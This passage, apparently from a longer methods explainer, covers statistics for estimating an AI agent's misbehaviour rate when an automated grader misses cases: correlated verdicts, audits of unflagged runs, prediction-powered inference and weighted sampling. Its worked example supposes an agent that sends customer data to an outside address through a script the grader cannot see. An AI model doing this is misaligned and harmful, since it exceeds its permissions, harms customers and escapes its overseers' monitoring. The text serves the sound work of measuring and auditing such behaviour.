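A grader that misinterprets a transcript once will probably misinterpret it again, so running it ten times on each transcript may not find the cases it misses. If each reading had an independent 0.30 chance of catching a long case, ten readings would catch 97% of such cases at least once, but repeated errors would probably make the actual figure lower.

The intraclass correlation ρ measures how alike repeated verdicts on the same item are, beyond what its true label explains. The number of independent verdicts that N repeated ones are worth is

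N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Zhang and Martinez found correlations between 0.50 and 0.93 on the easier of their two sets of questions, which made ten verdicts equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. More readings hardly help, because the equivalent number of independent verdicts never exceeds 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation.

These correlations make a common method for estimating error rates without trusted labels unreliable. A latent class model treats the true label as unknown and sorts items into two groups, one with many positive verdicts and one with few. The standard version assumes that repeated verdicts are independent given the true label, so it treats a judge that gives the same wrong verdict ten times as very reliable. Across 42 combinations of judge, prompt and question set, this version underestimated the total error rate every time, by a median of 31 percentage points.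 Its 95% interval for the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers never contained the true rate.

Zhang and Martinez use a beta-binomial model, which gives each item its own probability of a positive verdict. These probabilities follow a beta distribution whose average is the sensitivity for cases and the false-alarm rate for clean items. The parameter ρ sets how widely the probabilities spread, and both averages can also depend on a feature such as difficulty. On the easier set, the model's 95% intervals contained the true share of correct answers, and the true rate of accepting wrong ones, about 90% of the time.

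The model needs at least five verdicts per item to estimate ρ, and it can badly underestimate error rates when ρ is high. In simulations with a total error rate of 25 points and ten verdicts per item, it underestimated that rate by about 2 points at ρ = 0.50 but by 19 points at ρ = 0.90. It also assumes that the judge does better than chance. In seven settings on the harder questions, judges without a reference answer did no better than chance, and the intervals contained neither error rate in any of the seven.

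If the verdicts of the company's grader followed this model with a correlation of 0.80, ten readings would catch 42% of long cases at least once, compared with 30% for a single reading. The other 58% would receive ten "clean" verdicts, which would make them indistinguishable from runs without misbehaviour. The model can estimate the number of these missed cases only from the assumed shape of the beta distribution.

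Trusted labels provide the missing information. In the 35 settings where the judge was better than chance, revealing the true labels of 10% of items cut the average error in the estimated share of correct answers from 12.2 points to 2.7. Zhang and Martinez sampled those items in proportion to the true classes, which exaggerates the gain, because an evaluator wouldn't know the classes in advance. When an evaluator has a random sample of trusted labels and needs only an overall rate, Zhang and Martinez recommend methods such as prediction-powered inference, which don't rely on a model of how the judge errs.

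### Checking the model

Before using the curve, the company should test it on cases left out of the fit, one length band at a time. Suppose it labels 30 such cases of about 100,000 tokens, and the curve predicts that the grader will catch about 20. If the curve is right, the grader would usually catch between 15 and 25. If it caught only 12, the straight line is wrong and the company needs a bent curve or separate strata. A good average score across all held-out cases could hide this if short cases dominate the average. Dubois and colleagues compare models by how well they predict left-out data, which helps in choosing between a straight line and a bent one but doesn't show that either is good enough.

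The company should not apply the curve to runs longer than its longest calibration cases. Extending the line to 10 million tokens gives a sensitivity of 0.09, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.29 even if the line stays straight. One flag could represent anything from 3 to 48 cases. For runs that long, the company can report the number of confirmed flags as a minimum, or plant cases at that length and measure the sensitivity directly.

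Extrapolation is harder to notice when the model has several features. If all the long calibration cases are coding runs and all the accounting cases are short, the model will still produce a sensitivity estimate for long accounting runs, even though the calibration set contains none. Counting the calibration cases for each combination of domain and length band will reveal such gaps.

If the company changes the grader model, prompt or flagging threshold, it needs to regrade the calibration runs and refit the curve. A new agent requires more work, because its misbehaviour may be harder to recognise at the same transcript length, as Zhou and colleagues found with stronger models' wrong solutions. The company therefore needs fresh cases from the new agent, and it can start with a few dozen. If the old curve predicts that the grader will catch 20 of 40 cases and it catches 12, the gap is about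 two and a half standard deviations, and the company should refit the curve before it reports a rate for the new agent.

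## Estimating the misbehaviour that the grader never flags

A fitted curve describes how often the grader catches the kinds of misbehaviour in the calibration set, but there may be other kinds that the set lacks and the grader never catches. Suppose that, besides the 220 cases counted so far, the company's agent sent customer data to an outside address in 55 other runs, using a script whose contents don't appear in the transcript. The grader flags none of these. The company still has 108 flags, and correcting by length still gives 2.2%, but the true rate is 2.75%.

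Write u for the share of all cases that are of such a kind, here 55 out of 275, or 20%. The correction recovers only the other cases, so

true rate = corrected rate / (1 − u)

The same formula holds if the grader raises false alarms. If the grader flags undetectable cases at the same rate as clean runs, the correction counts those cases as clean.

The grader's output contains no information about u. The same 108 flags and the same calibration results would come from a true rate of 2.2% if no cases were undetectable, 2.75% if a fifth were, or 4.4% if half were. Grading more runs, improving the curve or adding calibration cases of the familiar kinds would not show which rate is correct. Zero flags, as in one batch in *Catching One in Five*, are therefore no evidence that the rate is zero.

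To estimate u, people have to read a random sample of the runs that the grader did not flag. Suppose reviewers confirm all 108 flags, then read 300 unflagged runs and find 3 more cases. Choi and colleagues separate what such labels establish alone from what random selection adds. From the labels alone, the number of cases could be anywhere from 111 to 9,703 (if every unread run is a case), which is a rate between 1.1% and 97%. If the company drew the 300 runs at random, the 95% interval for the rate is 1.4% to 3.9%.

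### Auditing unflagged runs at random

A random audit estimates the number of cases as

confirmed flags + unflagged runs × share of audited runs that are cases

For the company this is 108 + 9,892 × 3/300 = 207 cases, or 2.1%. The calculation doesn't use the grader's sensitivity, so it doesn't matter whether the grader missed a case because the transcript was long, the deviation was subtle or nobody had thought of that kind of misbehaviour. If the agent had also sent out customer data in those 55 runs, an audit of 300 would find about 5 cases on average instead of 3, provided reviewers could open the script.

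The drawback is the time this takes. At half an hour per run, the company spends 150 hours auditing 300 runs to find about three missed cases. If it drew all 300 from the 2,955 unflagged long runs, it would find about 11, because those runs contain 105 of the 112 missed cases. The estimated rate for long runs would be 5.1%, with an interval from 3.5% to 7.9%. But the audit would include none of the 6,937 unflagged short runs, so it would put no limit on the number of cases among them. If 2% of them were cases, that would be 139 cases, more than the grader missed in all the long runs.

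Dividing the audit between the two groups solves this. The standard error is smallest when each group's share of the audits is proportional to

N √(r(1 − r))

where N is the number of unflagged runs in the group and r is the share of them that are cases. Here that means about 210 long runs and 90 short ones, which gives a standard error of 0.44 percentage points, compared with 0.60 for 300 runs drawn from the whole unflagged set. However, this split relies on the company's belief that it has missed very few short cases. If the 90 short audits find nothing, as they usually would, up to 3.3% of the unflagged short runs could still be cases, and that would add 2.3 points to the overall rate. A company that wants a firm upper limit should audit more short runs than the formula suggests.

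### When an audit finds nothing

If a share r of the unflagged runs are cases, the chance that n random audits find none is (1 − r)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of r that makes this chance 5%:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If 300 audits of unflagged runs find no misbehaviour, the 95% upper confidence limit on the misbehaviour rate among those runs is about 1%, or 99 runs. Adding the 108 confirmed flags puts the limit on the overall rate at 2.1%. In the company's example, where the true overall rate is 2.2%, 300 audits would find no misbehaviour about 3% of the time, and the 2.1% limit would then be slightly too low. Lowering the limit to 0.1% of unflagged runs would take about 3,000 audits with no cases found.

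These limits assume that reviewers recognise every case of misbehaviour they read. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles to about 2% of the unflagged runs, and the overall rate could be as high as 3%. In general, the limit is about 3/n divided by the reviewers' sensitivity. The relevant sensitivity is for cases the grader missed, which are probably harder than average for people too. The company can estimate it by seeding the audit with cases that the grader has missed.

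### Combining random labels with the grader's verdicts

An evaluator can also draw the runs for labelling from the whole set, flagged and unflagged together, and use PPI++ to combine the labels with the grader's verdicts. As before, Y is 1 for a case and F is 1 for a flagged run. With m labelled runs and n others, the estimate is

θ = mean of Y in the labelled runs + λ × (mean of F in the other runs − mean of F in the labelled runs)

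The first term is the plain human estimate, which is right on average because the labelled runs are a random sample. The bracket is the difference between the grader's flag rates in two random parts of the same set. It averages zero over repeated draws, so adding a multiple of it introduces no bias. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that this holds for any fixed λ, even with a biased grader. The estimate therefore stays unbiased even if the grader's sensitivity varies with length, subtlety or anything else, or if the grader misses whole categories of misbehaviour.

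The bracketed term shows whether the labelled sample is unusual. Suppose the company labels 1,000 random runs and finds 20 cases of misbehaviour, 8 of which the grader had flagged. The grader flagged 0.80% of the labelled runs but 1.11% of the other 9,000, so the sample probably contains too few cases. With λ = 0.89, the estimate rises from 2.0% to 2.0% + 0.89 × 0.31% = 2.28%.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* derives the best λ and a second estimator that gives the same answer for yes-or-no verdicts. It is called the efficient-influence-function estimator, after the statistical theory that identifies the lowest variance achievable in large samples. Let μ(1) be the share of flagged runs that are cases and μ(0) the share of unflagged runs that are cases, both measured in the labelled sample. The estimator is

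θ = mean of μ(F) over all runs + mean of (Y − μ(F)) over the labelled runs

Here μ(1) is 8/8 and μ(0) is 12/992, or 1.21%. The first mean is 1.08% × 1 + 98.92% × 1.21% = 2.28%, as before. The second mean is zero because μ comes from the same labels. The best λ is (μ(1) − μ(0)) × n/(n + m), which gives the 0.89.

The audit used the same calculation, combining the share of cases among flagged runs with the share among unflagged ones. Because the labels come from a random sample of the target runs, the estimate doesn't need a sensitivity figure from another set of cases, as the Rogan–Gladen correction usually does. This advantage doesn't apply to labels from planted cases, last month's runs or another agent.

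Adding the grader's verdicts to the human labels makes the estimate more precise. In this example, it lowers the standard error from 0.46 points to 0.35, which would take nearly 1,800 labels without the grader. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that predictions reduce the number of labels needed by a fraction of about R², the share of the variation in the true labels that they explain. R² is 0.49 for the company's grader, so it roughly halves the number of labels needed. If the agent also had the 55 undetectable cases, R² would fall to 0.39 and the grader would save fewer labels, but the estimate would still be unbiased.

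With the same random labels, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* finds that these methods are much more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction. On votes between pairs of chatbot answers, their 90% intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide on average, compared with 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen. But those votes were split almost evenly between the two chatbots. When misbehaviour is rare, a random sample contains few cases. A calibration set with more cases may then measure sensitivity more precisely for the same amount of labelling, though its cases still have to resemble the ones being counted.

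The usual confidence intervals for PPI++ rely on large samples. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* found that its formulas became unreliable with fewer than 20 labels, but for rare misbehaviour even 100 may be too few. If 2.2% of runs contain misbehaviour, a random sample of 100 runs will include no cases about 11% of the time.

Reusing labels can also make intervals too narrow. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports a simulation in which a flexible correction was fitted to the same 200 labels used for the estimate. The resulting 95% intervals contained the truth only 87.1% of the time. Fitting the correction on one part of the labels and applying it to another raised this to 94.0%. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) recommends training the predictor only on outside data. The company should therefore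 not estimate the rate from the same audit labels it used to improve the grader's prompt.

### Drawing the labels within strata

*Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) applies PPI++ separately in each stratum and averages the results, weighting each stratum by its share of runs. Each stratum has its own λ, so the estimate can rely more on the grader where it is accurate. The company's grader has an R² of 0.90 on short runs and 0.29 on long ones, so long runs should receive most of the labels, and the best split is again about 70% long and 30% short.

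Fisch and colleagues prove that dividing the labels among strata in proportion to their size never increases the large-sample variance compared with not using strata. On a collection of summaries with human ratings, 300 ratings combined with an automatic grader gave an interval about as narrow as 600 ratings alone. For that result, they gave more labels to strata where the grader seemed less certain. An unreliable confidence score doesn't bias the estimate, but it can waste labels. The guarantees hold only in large samples, which is a serious limitation when a stratum contains two or three cases.

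Later work suggests that much of the benefit comes from stratifying. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, compared PPI-style corrections with a simpler method: divide items into ten groups by the grader's score, label a random sample of each, and take a weighted average of the human labels. Even the best possible fixed linear correction reduced the mean squared error by only another 1.0% to 5.3%, because grouping by score already uses most of the information in the score. A yes-or-no verdict gives only two groups, flagged and unflagged, and the weighted average of their human labels is the estimator that gave 2.28%.

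Across 19 question-answering systems, giving more labels to the groups where the grader seemed uncertain had effects ranging from a 49.5% reduction in mean squared error to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the grader was almost certain that evidence supported the answers in its highest-scoring group, so the rule cut that group's labels from 25 to 5, but people found that only 77% of those answers were supported. Learning the allocation from a pilot worked better on these systems, but the ordinary 95% intervals then contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

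Liu and colleagues recommend starting by giving each group labels in proportion to its size. Choi and colleagues found that this matters when the groups are very unequal. With 200 labels, their estimate of GPT-5.5's accuracy on a set of exam questions was typically off by 4.56 points when every confidence group got the same number of labels, and by 2.46 points when the labels were proportional. The best possible allocation reduced the error to 2.41 points.

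Neither study dealt with rates as low as the company's. If the company split 300 labels proportionally, only about three would go to flagged runs, too few to detect false alarms. Since there are only 108 flags, the company should read them all and divide the remaining labels among the unflagged runs.

### Giving some runs a higher chance of selection

A random audit can favour suspicious runs if every run has some chance of selection and the company records that chance. Each case found then counts as 1 divided by its selection probability.

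Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system of this kind that Pinterest has run every day for over a year. It estimates the share of views that go to content breaking a given policy. Each item's chance of selection is proportional to

(views)^ν × (risk score^γ + ε)

The risk score comes from Pinterest's enforcement models, and ν and γ control how strongly views and risk affect selection. The small constant ε ensures that even an item with a risk score near zero can be chosen. A language model labels the sampled items, and the estimate weights each one by its views divided by its chance of selection. Adding the risk score made the share of violations in the sample 6 to 11 times as high as sampling by views alone.

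A less accurate risk score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, a severely degraded score widened the interval by 63% and left the bias below 0.3% of the true rate. Relying too heavily on the score widened the interval more. Raising γ, which controls how strongly sampling depends on the score, from 0 to 1 narrowed the interval by about 46%, but at γ = 4 it was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1. A fifth of the items sampled at γ = 4 were violations, but a few items with tiny selection probabilities dominated the estimate.

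The same can happen in the company's audit. Suppose 500 of the 9,892 unflagged runs have warning signs, such as a blocked command or an unusual score, and these 500 contain 60 of the 112 missed cases. If the company audits 200 of the 500 and 200 of the other 9,392, it will find about 25 cases, compared with four or five if it drew all 400 at random from the unflagged runs. But the standard error falls only from 0.52 points to 0.51, because nearly all the uncertainty is about the 9,392 runs without warning signs. Auditing 75 runs with warning signs and 325 without would find fewer cases but lower the standard error to 0.43.

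Each case found among the suspicious runs counts as 2.5 cases, and each one found among the other runs counts as 47, so a single wrong label in the second group can move the overall rate by almost half a percentage point. When the measured rate jumps unexpectedly, Dobi and colleagues send experts the positive items that most influence the estimate. The company could do the same with its heavily weighted cases.

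Labelling errors cause a further problem when they are related to the sampling weights. Suppose reviewers recognise 90% of the cases with warning signs but only 50% of the others. The weighted count is about 54 + 26 = 80 missed cases, when the true number is 112. If the company measures the reviewers' sensitivity by counting every case in the audit equally, it gets 0.88, because nearly all those cases had warning signs. Dividing 80 by 0.88 gives only 91. Weighting each case by 1 divided by its selection probability gives a sensitivity of 0.71, which corrects the estimate to 112.

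Dobi and colleagues send a random part of the daily sample to human reviewers and use the same weights to estimate the language model's error rates.

The efficient-influence-function estimator also extends to unequal chances and to features such as length. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* outlines the extension for graders whose errors vary from case to case. Let m(x, F) be a predicted probability that a run with features x and verdict F is a case, let π be the run's chance of selection, and let R be 1 if reviewers labelled it and 0 if not. The estimate is the average over all runs of

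m(x, F) + (R/π) × (Y − m(x, F))

An unlabelled run contributes only its prediction. If a run is labelled, the second term corrects the prediction and weights the correction to represent similar runs that nobody read. A poor prediction makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it, provided that the prediction doesn't depend on the labels used to correct it and that the selection probabilities are right.

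The company can also update the prediction after each label and use it to choose the next run. Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, prove that this kind of estimator stays unbiased if every remaining run keeps a minimum chance of selection. Their first variance formula sometimes gave intervals that were too narrow when labels were limited, so they added a correction. They also found that choosing runs adaptively was sometimes less efficient than uniform sampling or ordinary prediction-powered inference. For a first audit, sampling from a few strata with fixed selection probabilities is easier to run and check.

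### Reporting a range

An evaluator that can't run a random audit can still show how the corrected rate depends on u. The table takes the company's estimate corrected by length, and its interval of 1.6% to 3.8%, and divides each figure by 1 − u.

| Share of cases the grader can't detect (u) | Average sensitivity over all cases | Low end | Central estimate | High end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.49 | 1.6% | 2.2% | 3.8% |
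| 10% | 0.44 | 1.8% | 2.4% | 4.2% |
| 25% | 0.37 | 2.1% | 2.9% | 5.1% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 3.2% | 4.4% | 7.6% |

The second column expresses the same assumption as an average sensitivity. Instead of choosing u, the evaluator can choose the lowest average sensitivity that seems plausible and divide the confirmed flagged share by it. With 1.08% flagged, a sensitivity of 0.25 gives a misbehaviour rate of about 4.4%. Either way, the evaluator should report results for several assumed values, because more data would not correct a wrong assumption.

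The company should base its values of u on evidence where possible. It can list the kinds of misbehaviour that its policy forbids, plant cases of each and see which kinds the grader never flags. It can then check how many of the incidents found by other means, such as complaints and server logs, were of those kinds. If 3 of 12 were, u would be about 25%, with an interval from 9% to 53%. People are more likely to complain about visible damage, so even that interval may be too low, and the company has good reason to include the 50% row.

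A random audit rules out some of the rates in the table. The audit that found 3 cases in 300 put the overall rate between 1.4% and 3.9%, so a rate of 7.6% is implausible if the reviewers recognised every case they read. If they recognised only half, the interval becomes 1.8% to 6.8%. With an audit, the main assumption to vary is the share of cases the reviewers missed.

Without an audit, the company could report its result like this: "Reviewers confirmed misbehaviour in 1.1% of runs. After correcting for cases missed in short and long transcripts, we estimate 2.2%, with a 95% interval of 1.6% to 3.8%. If a quarter of all cases are undetectable to the grader, the estimate is 2.9% and the interval extends to 5.1%. We have not audited unflagged runs, so the undetectable share could be larger."
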